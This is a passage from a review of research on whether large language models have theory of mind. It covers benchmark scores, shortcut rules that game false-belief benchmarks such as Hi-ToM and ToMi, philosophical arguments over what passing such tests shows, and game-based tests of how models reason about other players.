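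Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score for listing, an F1 of 61.6 out of 100. F1 combines how much of the model's list is correct with how much of the reference list it covers. The top score for labelling was higher, at 86%, but no model got more than 75% of the labels for who has access to information right. Models were better at listing the facts of a story than at working out which characters knew them.

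Some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but still made errors when listing the characters' beliefs, such as saying that an absent character knew what had happened. Gemma-3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of nine models on the ordinary questions. The two tests therefore measure different things. However, a wrong list does not prove that the model used the wrong belief when it answered the question, because the model writes the list separately, on request.

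The scores also depend heavily on other language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, though it scored only 72.9 against lists people had made for 21 other stories. GPT-5 decided which beliefs matched. When Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama-3.3 70B as the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking of the models barely changed. Gemini's score of 61.6 therefore doesn't measure the share of human beliefs it understood.

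### Searching for shortcuts

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) checked eight benchmarks for shortcuts because they wanted to use such data for training. They ran two tests and counted a benchmark as prone to shortcuts if it failed either one.

For the first test, they showed a language model a small sample of questions with answers and asked it to suggest simple rules that might predict the answers. One such rule is to pick the last container mentioned. They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same benchmark. A rule h counted as a shortcut if

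A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.2

A(h) is the share of questions that rule h gets right. A₀ is the score from guessing or from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. With two equally common answers, A₀ is 50%, and a rule must get at least 70% right. The improvement over A₀ must also be statistically significant.

The second test looks for giveaways in the wording, such as correct answers that tend to be longer or to share more words with the story. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

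I(Z;Y) = Σ p(z,y) log [ p(z,y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

Z is a feature of an answer option, such as its length, and Y is whether the option is correct. The sum runs over every combination of their values and is zero if Z gives no information about Y. Zhong and colleagues divided the sum by the total uncertainty about Y, so that a feature that fully determines Y scores 1, and then averaged the scores of all the features. A benchmark failed if the average was 0.15 or more.

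If every question had two options and the longer one were right 75% of the time, length would score about 0.19. But averaging across features can hide a strong clue. If one feature predicted every answer and nine others carried no information about the answers, the average would be only 0.1, and the benchmark would pass.

Four of the eight benchmarks had shortcuts: ExploreToM, FANToM, Hi-ToM and ToMi, a 2019 set of computer-generated Sally-Anne stories. The other four, OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM, passed. The table shows the main rules that Zhong and colleagues found.

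| Benchmark | Rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | For a question about a room, give the only or most prominent room. For a container, give the last one mentioned. | 87% |
| ToMi | If the question says "really" or "now", give the last container. If it says "beginning", give the first. | 75% |
| FANToM | If asked whether someone knows something, say yes if their name appears in the conversation. For a two-option question about a fact, reject the option that says the text "does not provide" the answer. | 86% of the questions covered |
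| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the outermost person left. | 95% |

Questions that only require tracking objects and people were the most vulnerable to shortcuts. Questions about intentions were much less vulnerable, because their answers do not follow from a list of who was where.

Some of these rules are less damaging than they seem. In ToMi, the last container is the right answer to where the apple *really* is. Such questions check whether the model has followed the story, and the rule for answering them does not show what Sally believes. A model can therefore get a high overall score on ToMi while reasoning poorly about beliefs, but these rules do not explain a high score on the belief questions.

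The FANToM rules also do little to raise a model's strict score. A model that says yes for everyone named in the conversation fails any set in which somebody missed the information, and the strict score leaves out the questions about facts. GPT-5.5 is therefore unlikely to have reached 67.4% by using these rules.

### How a fourth-order question becomes an easy one

The Hi-ToM rule is more damaging because it applies to the nested questions the benchmark was made for. In one of the stories by He and colleagues, Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella enter a workshop where a pear is in a red treasure chest. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase, and then she, Charlotte and Benjamin leave. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella then puts it back in the chest and leaves.

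| Person leaving | Where the pear is when they leave |
|---|---|
| Emma | Blue suitcase |
| Charlotte | Blue suitcase |
| Benjamin | Blue suitcase |
| Aiden | Blue crate |
| Isabella | Red treasure chest |

Where does Emma think that Benjamin thinks that Aiden thinks that Isabella thinks the pear is? Full reasoning requires tracking the beliefs of all four people. Emma left first and doesn't know about the later moves, so as far as she knows, everyone still believes the pear is in the suitcase. The rule needs only the outermost person, the first one named in the question. That is Emma, and the pear was in the suitcase when she left, so the answer is the suitcase whoever the other three are.

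The rule fails if the outermost person stayed long enough to see the pear move after someone else had left. For the question "Where does Aiden think that Emma thinks the pear is?", the rule gives the crate, but the right answer is the suitcase, because Aiden saw Emma leave while the pear was there. The rule gives the right answer to 13 of the 20 possible second-order questions about two different people in this story.

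Zhong and colleagues report that the rule does much better, scoring 95% overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions. This is surprising, because He and colleagues say they chose the people in each question at random, which should produce many questions like the one about Aiden and Emma. The rule also ignores the false claims that characters make in half of the stories. The questions Zhong and colleagues tested may have included few of these harder cases.

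If the rule uses whichever of the people named in the question left first, instead of the outermost person, it works for every such question about the pear, at least until the characters start talking. Everyone in the room sees every move and departure, so nobody in the chain can believe that the first person to leave knows about later moves, and anyone who stayed longer knows this. The new rule is sound reasoning about this kind of story, but it only requires finding the earliest departure, so a model could answer every fourth-order question about the pear correctly without representing what one character thinks about another.

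### Reading the scores

A score on one of these benchmarks should be compared with the best known shortcut as well as with guessing. A model that gets 90% on Hi-ToM is far above chance but still below a rule that looks up one departure. High scores on questions that a shortcut can answer are therefore weak evidence that a model follows beliefs. Low scores are still informative, because the model failed even though an easier way to the answer was available.

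Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark that passes their audit may still contain shortcuts they missed. They also note that the four affected benchmarks were designed for testing, and that the shortcuts are a more serious problem in training because training can reward a model for learning them.

A model may not use a shortcut even when a benchmark contains one. On the four affected benchmarks, the rules beat GPT-4o by more than ten points, so GPT-4o cannot have been following them consistently. GPT-4's 2023 results on Hi-ToM are even harder to explain by a shortcut, because its strict score was nearly zero on fourth-order questions, where Zhong and colleagues found the rule to be almost always right. By contrast, a model they trained on Hi-ToM did better on third- and fourth-order questions than on easier ones, as it would if it followed the rule.

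A more direct check uses questions where the shortcut and proper reasoning give different answers. The question about Aiden and Emma works well for this. A model that tracks Emma's belief answers the suitcase, one that uses the original rule answers the crate, and one that just reports where the pear is answers the treasure chest.

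## What a correct answer does and does not show

Researchers who agree on a model's score can still disagree about what it means. In Ullman's paraphrase, Kosinski argued in the first version of his study (February 2023) that either the standard tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must re-examine the tests and perhaps abandon them. He chose to trust the tests.

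Doubting these tests is less drastic than it sounds. Bloom and German criticised the false-belief task in 2000, long before any model could pass it, because children need more than theory of mind to succeed. Some evidence also suggests that the tests measure more in people than a feel for which words go together. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains how Trott and colleagues checked this with GPT-3's word probabilities. If these probabilities had fully predicted people's answers to a false-belief story, exposure to language alone might explain human theory of mind. But Hu and colleagues report that GPT-3 struggled to match or explain what people did.

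Ullman rejected the dilemma. He argued that the models of the time did not really pass, since small changes to the stories led them to answer wrongly. He expected later models to do better, so he also argued that a test can be good evidence about children but poor evidence about machines. People judge a mind partly by what they know of how it works. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who wishes you a nice day, but not a recording that does the same. Likewise, researchers know that a model has read far more text than any child has heard, and have reason to think the two are built differently.

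Hu, Ullman and colleagues compare this with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. Researchers conclude that the animal recognises itself if it touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising anything, but the test could still be a good one for animals.

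A pass on the same test can be stronger evidence of theory of mind in a child than in a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of children and models with theory of mind pass. If only 10% of children without it pass, a pass is nine times as likely from a child who has it as from one who does not. If 60% of models without it pass, because they were trained on so many similar stories, a pass is only one and a half times as likely from a model that has it as from one that does not. Controls that make the test harder to pass without theory of mind, such as Kosinski's sixteen questions per task, make a pass more informative.

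Ullman also wanted researchers to start by strongly presuming that models lack theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none. This tendency is a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes in conversation, but a weaker reason to discount its score on a controlled test. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, add that dismissing models as "just next-token predictors" needs justification too.

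### The case for judging by behaviour

Kosinski cites Alan Turing and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has that another person, an animal or a computer can think. Turing noted that people politely assume their friends think rather than argue over it.

John Searle's "Chinese room" is a famous objection to this view. Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who follows written instructions for answering messages in Chinese. The answers convince people outside that the person in the room understands Chinese, but that person understands none of the messages or answers. Searle concluded that a computer following instructions does not understand language either.

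Kosinski agrees that there is no understanding in the room, but thinks the room is more like a single neuron than a whole network. He imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room, whose operator follows instructions to do exactly what that neuron did. No operator understands Chinese, but Kosinski thinks the brain as a whole still would. He then starts again from one room and builds up. A few million rooms, trained to predict the next word of Chinese texts, could write Chinese and solve false-belief tasks. If enough rooms were added and changed, they would become the replica brain. Kosinski concludes that theory of mind must appear somewhere along the way, and leaves readers to decide whether current models have reached that point.

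This argument works against people who think no machine could have theory of mind, but Ullman accepts that computers could in principle have any human mental ability. The replica is convincing because it copies how the brain works as well as the answers it produces. A network that produces the same answers in a different way might not have the same ability.

Kosinski also found that the models' scores on his two types of task correlated at 0.98, which he took as a sign that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, drives both. But his eleven models ranged from small and old to large and new, and any two skills that improve with size and training would correlate across such a group.

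He argued more persuasively that failing a few tasks does not prove a model lacks theory of mind, just as a flock of white swans does not prove that there are no black ones. Ullman claimed that the models had no *general* method, and a clear failure does support that claim. However, people are supposed to have a general method, and they failed half of the altered stories that Strachan and colleagues gave them.

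### The 2025 letter

Pang and colleagues responded to Kosinski's 2024 *PNAS* study in a letter to the journal in July 2025. They wanted researchers to study models as they study animals, by ruling out simpler explanations one at a time and building a case from several kinds of evidence. They suspected that developers had trained or engineered newer models to solve these tasks, because the models had improved so suddenly. A model trained this way should wrongly attribute false beliefs to people, for example when a container is transparent and the person can see what is inside.

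Both davinci-003 and newer models have made this mistake. But Pi and colleagues found that more explicit prompts helped, so the models may just have failed to work out what the character could see.

Pang and colleagues also suggested tasks with a radically different pattern, not just new names and objects. Such tasks are a better test because they do not depend on one kind of error that could have several causes.

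### Same answers or same method

Hu and colleagues put their distinction between matching people's answers and matching their computation more formally. When people see what someone does, they form a view of what that person thinks. This can be written as a function f that turns an action A into a mental state M:

f(A) = M

A model has its own function, f′, which gives M′. The claim that a model has theory of mind can then mean three things, each stronger than the one before:

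- The model gives the same answers as people (M′ = M).
- It also reaches them by the same computation (f′ = f).
- That computation also uses a theory of how mental states cause actions, and runs it backwards to infer the mental states from the actions.

Psychologists have not settled whether people do the last of these. People might instead imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or judge that person's mental state directly from visible cues.

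Most of the evidence for theory of mind in models comes from their answers, while most of the evidence against it comes from altered stories, which researchers use to argue that models compute their answers differently from people. These two claims can both be right. In their review of this research, *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) conclude that models perform much as people do but by different internal processes.

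Hu and colleagues prefer to study a model's computation rather than its behaviour, because nobody can list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. In their version of Ullman's multiplication example, a program looks up stored answers. Its score rises as its developers add the answers it misses, but it never learns to multiply. The companies behind closed models may likewise train on the questions researchers send in, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that no longer change.

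They also warn that a test may not measure theory of mind at all. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. Models can also fail for reasons unrelated to minds, such as a long text, many characters or a detail that requires physical reasoning. The wording can mislead too, because if a story mentions that Sam cannot taste what is in a closed bag, readers may wonder why it mentions this and decide that she must rely on the label.

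Some official answers are open to dispute, including some of FANToM's. In a story from another benchmark, a hard drive holds audio files but is "confusingly" labelled as holding video files. A new engineer reads the label after her boss tells her to ignore it. The official answer assumes that she believes her boss, but the story never states that she trusts her boss, and the word "confusingly" leads readers to expect a confused character.

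Hu and colleagues suggest adding controls for such difficulties and asking people the same questions. They also favour tests that change the scene but keep the principle. For example, a system that has seen someone cross a bridge to avoid walking around a pit should expect that person to go through a hole in a barrier to avoid walking around the barrier.

### Fruit and films

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They argue that a real theory of mind need not be the one people use, but it should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, work in different settings, and make predictions that agree with its explanations.

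In the first setting, ContainerWorld, a character called Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason cannot see inside, but he has a belief about what each one contains, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to say which container he would open. The researchers tried all 243 combinations of Jason's beliefs, his preferences and the actual contents, and recorded the probability that GPT-4o gave each answer.

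Jason should cross the room to the basket only if he thinks the basket has something he likes and the box doesn't. This is true for 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes, so always answering "the box" would be correct 85% of the time. The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with those of several simple programs. One combined beliefs, tastes and effort, as in a standard account of human reasoning. Others left out some of these, including one that always chose the box. GPT-4o's answers matched the full program's most closely, so it must have correctly chosen the basket at least some of the time.

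The second setting, MovieWorld, replaces fruit with films. The character is at a foreign film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Both last two hours, so the character can't watch both in full. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. The early film corresponds to the nearby box and the late film to the distant basket, with waiting in place of walking. GPT-4o's answers again matched the full program best, but less closely than before, and a program that ignored beliefs came second.

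Muchovej and colleagues then measured how well GPT-4o's answers in one setting predicted its answers in the other. They also reversed the problem, telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking what he believes, what he likes, or both. A correlation of 1 would mean one set of answers perfectly predicted the other, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between settings | 95% confidence interval |
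|---|---|---|
| What he will do | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What he believes | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| What he likes | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| What he believes and likes | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

GPT-4o was most reliable about beliefs, which most tests of language models ask about, and least reliable about tastes.

However, the two settings are not fully equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance has to sit through it in a mixed film, so it could make sense for them to wait for a pure action film even when a mixed one starts sooner. A person who did this, and otherwise followed the same rule in both settings, would change only 2 of the 27 answers. Because so few answers are "the basket", those two changes would lower the correlation for actions from 1 to 0.78. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.48 is still lower, but some of its shortfall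 from 1 could come from the design.

The last test compared GPT-4o's predictions with its inferences within one setting. Suppose Jason thinks that the box holds apples and the basket oranges, and he walks to the basket. If GPT-4o predicts this walk when he dislikes apples but not when he likes both fruits, then on seeing the walk it should infer that he dislikes apples. Bayes' rule gives the inference that a set of predictions implies:

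P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) · P(m)

Here m is the mental state to be inferred, a is the action and n is Jason's other mental states. Suppose GPT-4o gives the walk a probability of 90% if he dislikes apples and 10% if he likes both fruits. If those are the only possibilities and both are equally likely at the start, it should give a 90% probability that he dislikes apples.

GPT-4o's inferences did not closely match the implied ones in either setting. Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient check, in which they gave GPT-4o the mental state it had inferred from an action and tested whether it would predict that action. It fell short of a perfect score here too. Their conclusion that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated is too strong, because an imperfect match can still be partial. The results do suggest that GPT-4o was not using a single consistent theory for both.

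### Would people or newer models pass?

No people took these tests. The full program represents a theory of how people reason, and real people are less coherent. In the violin story, for example, adults who knew the violin's location predicted Vicki's search differently from adults who didn't, although her belief was the same. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) notes that weighing every option another person has is so demanding that some researchers think people use simpler strategies. People's inferences from seeing Alice and Bob share a burrito also depend on what else they think the two could have done. They may well imagine different alternatives at a film festival than in a room with two containers.

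We would therefore need human results to interpret GPT-4o's correlation of 0.48. It would be a real difference from people if their predictions in the two settings had a correlation of 0.9, but if theirs was about 0.5, people would fail the standard too.

Muchovej and colleagues avoided a human benchmark because a model might have a theory of mind unlike ours. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly argues that we can credit a model with mental states such as beliefs without assuming they are equivalent to human ones, as we do with animals. This is a good reason not to require a model to answer as people do, but it does not justify requiring it to be more coherent than people are.

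The researchers also tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expect other models to perform similarly because earlier work found that language models struggle to infer causes from statistical patterns, but they accept that later models might develop a theory of mind.

Evidence on newer models is indirect. On SimpleToM, the gap between inferring what people know and predicting what they do was much smaller for the reasoning model o1-preview than for GPT-4o. *DialToM* (2026) found that all 14 models it tested were better at inferring the mental states in a conversation than at predicting what would follow. On a scale from 0 to 1, this gap was 0.24 to 0.33 for Gemini 3 Pro, depending on the type of conversation, and 0.87 to 0.90 for DeepSeek V3. Prediction may be the harder task, so the gap does not show that the models are inconsistent. But models differ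 too much for GPT-4o to represent them all. Muchovej and colleagues have published their code and data, so others could repeat the test on current models and on people.

### What evidence each side should accept

People who judge models by their behaviour should look at more than scores on familiar kinds of story. If a model's answers change when only the story's setting changes, and people's answers do not, this should count against the model. Success on a task with a new structure should count for more than success on another forty stories about moved objects.

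People who judge theory of mind by the computation behind an answer should say in advance which computation they are looking for and what result would persuade them. Otherwise they can always attribute a success to a shortcut that nobody has found yet. If a model's judgements carried over from fruit to films as well as people's do, and its predictions were as consistent with its inferences as people's are, sceptics could still doubt that it has theory of mind. But they would need evidence that it used some other method, not just the possibility that it did.

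We should also judge evidence from inside the models by the same standard as evidence about children. Sahin and colleagues found that general mechanisms that also deal with out-of-date photographs contribute to models' answers on false-belief tasks. Three-year-olds have trouble with the photograph task as well as the Sally-Anne task, so children may also depend on general abilities to pass. The objection that this is not theory of mind, because photographs have no minds, might therefore apply to children too.

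## Games and joint tasks

In most theory of mind tests, the model reads a story and answers a question about a character such as Sally or Mary, and nothing further depends on its answer. In a game or a shared task, the model chooses its own actions, which affect what the other players do next.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this difference to separate literal theory of mind (stating or predicting what others think or do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own actions accordingly). Psychologists rarely separate the two in people, because they expect someone who can predict what a friend will do to act on the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume this of a language model.

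### Predicting well and playing badly

Their simplest example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays the same move 100 times in a row. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best strategy is to play paper every time. Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is how far a player falls short of the best strategy against that opponent:

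Regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is what the best strategy earns in round t, rₜ is what the player earns, and the sum runs over all rounds. Regret is then calculated again for an imaginary player that always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. If the second figure is much lower than the first, the model predicted better than it played.

LLaMA2-70B without instruction tuning correctly predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves. Replying to a wrong prediction adds 1.5 points of regret on average, so if the model had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05 per round. Its actual regret was 0.97, only slightly below the regret of 1 for a player who picks the three moves equally often.

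| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Picking the three moves equally often is the Nash equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. It makes sense against an unknown expert but not against someone who has played rock fifty times in a row.

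Predicting another rock takes little understanding of minds, since a model trained to continue text will continue a run of rocks. The simple learning program, which just keeps a table of what has happened, also does well on both measures. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define functional theory of mind by what a player achieves, not how it does so. A model can therefore have low regret without reasoning about a mind, though high regret does show that it failed to use what it could predict.

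By contrast, the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a smaller reasoning model, played slightly better than the learning program but predicted only 64% of the moves. Against an opponent that changed its moves according to a tit-for-tat rule, however, its regret was 0.91, hardly better than playing at random.

### GPT-5 against people

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used opponents that adapt. In its inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking otherwise. The models and 67 people played 150 rounds as the employee. The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for how its own choices changed the employee's expectations.

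Three of the models played under two prompts. One asked only for a choice, and the other asked the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

| Player | Average payoff per round | Payoff when asked to predict first | Accuracy of those predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
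| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | |
| People | About 27 | Not tested | |

GPT-5 did about as well as people, and so did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. Asking for a prediction helped all three models, but good predictions cannot explain the gains of DeepSeek and Gemini. More likely, the prompt helped them by making them repeat the same choice less often. DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds with the ordinary prompt, which an employer that tracks its choices can easily exploit, and in 40% with the prediction prompt.

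Asking a model to name its opponent's strategy and likely next move before choosing can also make it play worse. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested this in a two-choice game of hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins by matching the opponent's choice and the hider by avoiding it. With the request, GPT-5.4 scored about 9 points more per 50-round match as hider, with no clear change as seeker. Against an opponent that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points less as seeker and 32 less as hider, although its matches with and without the request may have differed in other settings too.

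To find out what strategy each player in the inspection game was following, Sohail and colleagues fitted several cognitive models to the choices. A cognitive model here is a formula that predicts a player's next choice from the earlier rounds. The simplest learning formula repeats whatever has paid well. A second one tracks how often the employer inspects. The third, called influence play, also allows for what the employer is learning about the employee:

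Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + η·δᴾ + κ·δ^Q

P is the employee's estimate of the chance that the employer will not inspect. The term δᴾ is the difference between what the employer just did and what the employee expected, and δ^Q is the difference between what the employee just did and what the employee thinks the employer expected. An employee who has just worked, and thinks the employer expected shirking, should expect the employer to become less likely to inspect, so P goes up. The weights η and κ set how much these two differences change P. If κ is zero, the employee tracks only the employer's habits.

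Influence play fitted people and GPT-5 best. When the models predicted first, it also fitted GPT-4.1 and Gemini best, while DeepSeek's best fit changed from repeating choices that had brought high rewards to tracking the employer's habits. However, the best-fitting formula can still describe a player poorly. A simulation of DeepSeek using its best-fitting formula under the ordinary prompt worked in 66% of rounds, compared with 1.4% for the real DeepSeek. The simulation of GPT-5 came much closer, changing its choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for the real GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore played roughly as if it were allowing for the employer's learning, but the fit does not establish that it was.

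Their other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three different depths. Suppose both sides have mostly played rock. A depth-0 opponent tends to repeat its own past moves, so it will probably play rock and lose to paper. A depth-1 opponent expects the player to repeat rock, so it plays paper and loses to scissors. A depth-2 opponent expects the player to counter its rock with paper, so it plays scissors and loses to rock. To win, a player has to reason exactly one step further than the opponent.

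GPT-5 beat the average of the 172 people at every depth, and it was the only player whose score rose as the opponent's depth increased. People's scores fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell sharply. When DeepSeek predicted first, its score fell less with depth but was no higher overall. Another cognitive model was used to estimate how deep each player thought the opponent's reasoning went. Its estimates suggested that GPT-5 adjusted correctly to all three opponents, while people clearly did so only against the simplest. That analysis excluded the 45% of rounds in which no belief was dominant, and players who adjusted correctly more often did not score significantly higher.

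The comparison also favoured GPT-5, which had a list of the last ten rounds and no time limit, while people had no list and three seconds to choose. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that only GPT-5 had the list. GPT-5 may be better than people at spotting patterns in a written record but no better at understanding an opponent.

### Shared housework

The results look very different in *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which gave models joint tasks in a simulated house. Most tasks involve two or three agents, each of which can enter only some rooms and has private information, such as which cabinet an object belongs in. The agents can send only a few messages, and in over half of the tasks some of them cannot message each other directly.

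The researchers write Kᵦ(φ) for "agent B knows that φ", where φ might be that the bowl is on the table. If agent C has to check that B knows this, the goal becomes K_C(Kᵦ(φ)). At the end, each agent answers belief questions drawn from these statements, such as what another agent thinks the state of the fridge is. Task success depends only on whether every object ends up as it should, not on these statements.

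The 300 tasks are split evenly between a standard set and a hard set. The researchers ran each test task three times. On the hard set, the seven models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average, but none completed any task in all three runs. The table gives the average success rate per run for four of the models.

| Model | Standard set: belief questions | Standard set: tasks | Hard set: belief questions | Hard set: tasks |
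|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 27.5% | 39.2% | 63.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini Flash | 27.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 44.2% | 3.3% |
| o3 | 34.2% | 12.5% | 52.5% | 5.0% |

Comparing 45% with zero exaggerates the gap, because the 45% is an average over single runs and the zero is for three successes in a row. Over single runs, the seven models still completed only 3% to 8% of the hard tasks. But the two Gemini models did better on the standard tasks than on the belief questions about them, so models are not always better at reporting what others know than at acting on it.

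The way the researchers made the hard set also widened the gap. A coding agent wrote its tasks after seeing examples, 90% of which were tasks that leading models had failed. Task success fell, as intended, but all seven models did better on the belief questions, which suggests that these questions had become easier. As with ExploreToM, the low scores do not measure how often models would fail in an ordinary house.

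### Secret words and silent agreement

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns a board game into a test that needs no physical world. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*. Each turn, Alice gets a three-digit code and gives a public hint for each digit. For 2-3-4 she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and Eve both try to guess the code. Eve can see all the earlier hints and codes but not the keywords. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice within eight turns, so Alice needs hints that are clear to Bob but not to Eve.

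Pairs of people won four of ten games against an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played Eve. When Lupu and colleagues replaced the human Bob with a model and replayed the human hints, Claude 3.7 won 17% of games and no other model won more than 7%. Because the hints were replayed, Alice could not adapt them to her new partner as a person playing live would.

The researchers also asked models playing Alice to predict Eve's guess. All the models except Llama-3.1-70B, including the reasoning models o1 and Claude 3.7, predicted that Eve would find the code on nearly every turn, but she found it about 52% of the time. They even predicted this for the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Reminding them that Eve did not know the keywords did not help. If a model really expected Eve to succeed, it should have given different hints.

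Llama-3.1-70B also did slightly better than the newer models on a version of the false-belief task, in which Eve learns the keywords and then says what another interceptor would have thought they were. It was less accurate about Eve's exact guess, however, partly because a model that always predicts she will succeed is right about half the time. It also played the game worse than DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, which were the best interceptors against human pairs. The reasoning models played better but were worse at predicting what a player without their information would think, much as the distilled DeepSeek-R1 was better at playing than at predicting.

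In other games, players have to agree without exchanging messages. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this problem to Thomas Schelling, who argued that people often solve it by choosing whatever stands out. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) made the choice depend on what each player knows. In their game, a tailor and a surgeon have to pick the same word from *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*. The researchers varied which players knew the other's profession, but both players always knew who knew what.

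| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both of them |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | Scalpel | The surgeon can only go by their own work, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either profession |

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. In the third, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. The other thirteen models, most of them small, did much worse. In the second condition, they typically agreed on the expected word in 20% to 30% of games, often because the tailor did not account for what the surgeon didn't know. Some correctly described what both players knew but still failed to pick the same word.

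The expected answer in the third condition is debatable. A tailor who sees *scalpel* on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon, and a surgeon who sees *fabric* might guess that the other is a tailor. Both could then reasonably choose *stitches*. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people, so it is unclear whether people would choose the bicycle.

Each model also played with a copy of itself, and the two could agree simply because they reason alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests teams that cannot exchange messages or learn from earlier rounds. It compares their scores with the score expected at a Nash equilibrium in which the players randomise independently. A team that beats this score must be coordinating, but the players may do so without working out what the other knows, either because they find the same option striking or because they reason in exactly the same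 way.

### Why the results differ

GPT-5 outplayed people at rock-paper-scissors, while the best models could not reliably work together to move objects around a house. These results come from different models, and the tasks differ even more than the models do.

| | Rock-paper-scissors | Choosing a word | Decrypto | EnactToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other players | One program | One copy of the model | One partner and one opponent | Usually one or two partners |
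| Communication | None | None | Public hints | A few messages, often only to certain agents |
| Length of a game | 40 rounds, one choice in each | One choice | Up to eight turns | About 19 turns on average |
| When a mistake shows | After each round | At the end | After each turn | Often not until a partner has acted |

In rock-paper-scissors, the model sees the payoffs and finds out after every round whether it was right, so it can correct its view of the opponent. An agent in EnactToM, by contrast, may get no sign that its partner is missing a fact. In one failure that Juneja and colleagues describe, an agent revealed which cabinet to use only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one.

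With more partners, the agent also has to decide whom to tell, and a limit on messages makes each wrong decision more serious. In another task, only one agent knew which table to use. It first tried to message a partner it could not reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the partner it could reach.

Mistakes also compound over a long sequence. An agent that takes the right step 90% of the time would win easily at rock-paper-scissors. But if a joint task needs ten right steps in a row, the same agent would finish about 35% of the time and succeed in all three runs only 4% of the time. A model could therefore reason about its partners fairly well and still score close to zero on EnactToM.

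### Understanding minds or making plans

One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to give the model the right answer about the other player and see whether it then acts well. Xie and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 on 54 decisions from recorded games of hide-and-seek. GPT-5.4 made the best choice 66.7% of the time when it had to estimate what the opponent expected, and 96.3% of the time when it was told. Its main difficulty in this game was therefore working out what the opponent expected rather than acting on it.

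However, a game with two options and one move at a time requires almost no planning. It also shows little about beliefs, because any forecast above 50% leads to the same move. A player can do well with quite inaccurate estimates, and GPT-5.4's estimates of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%.

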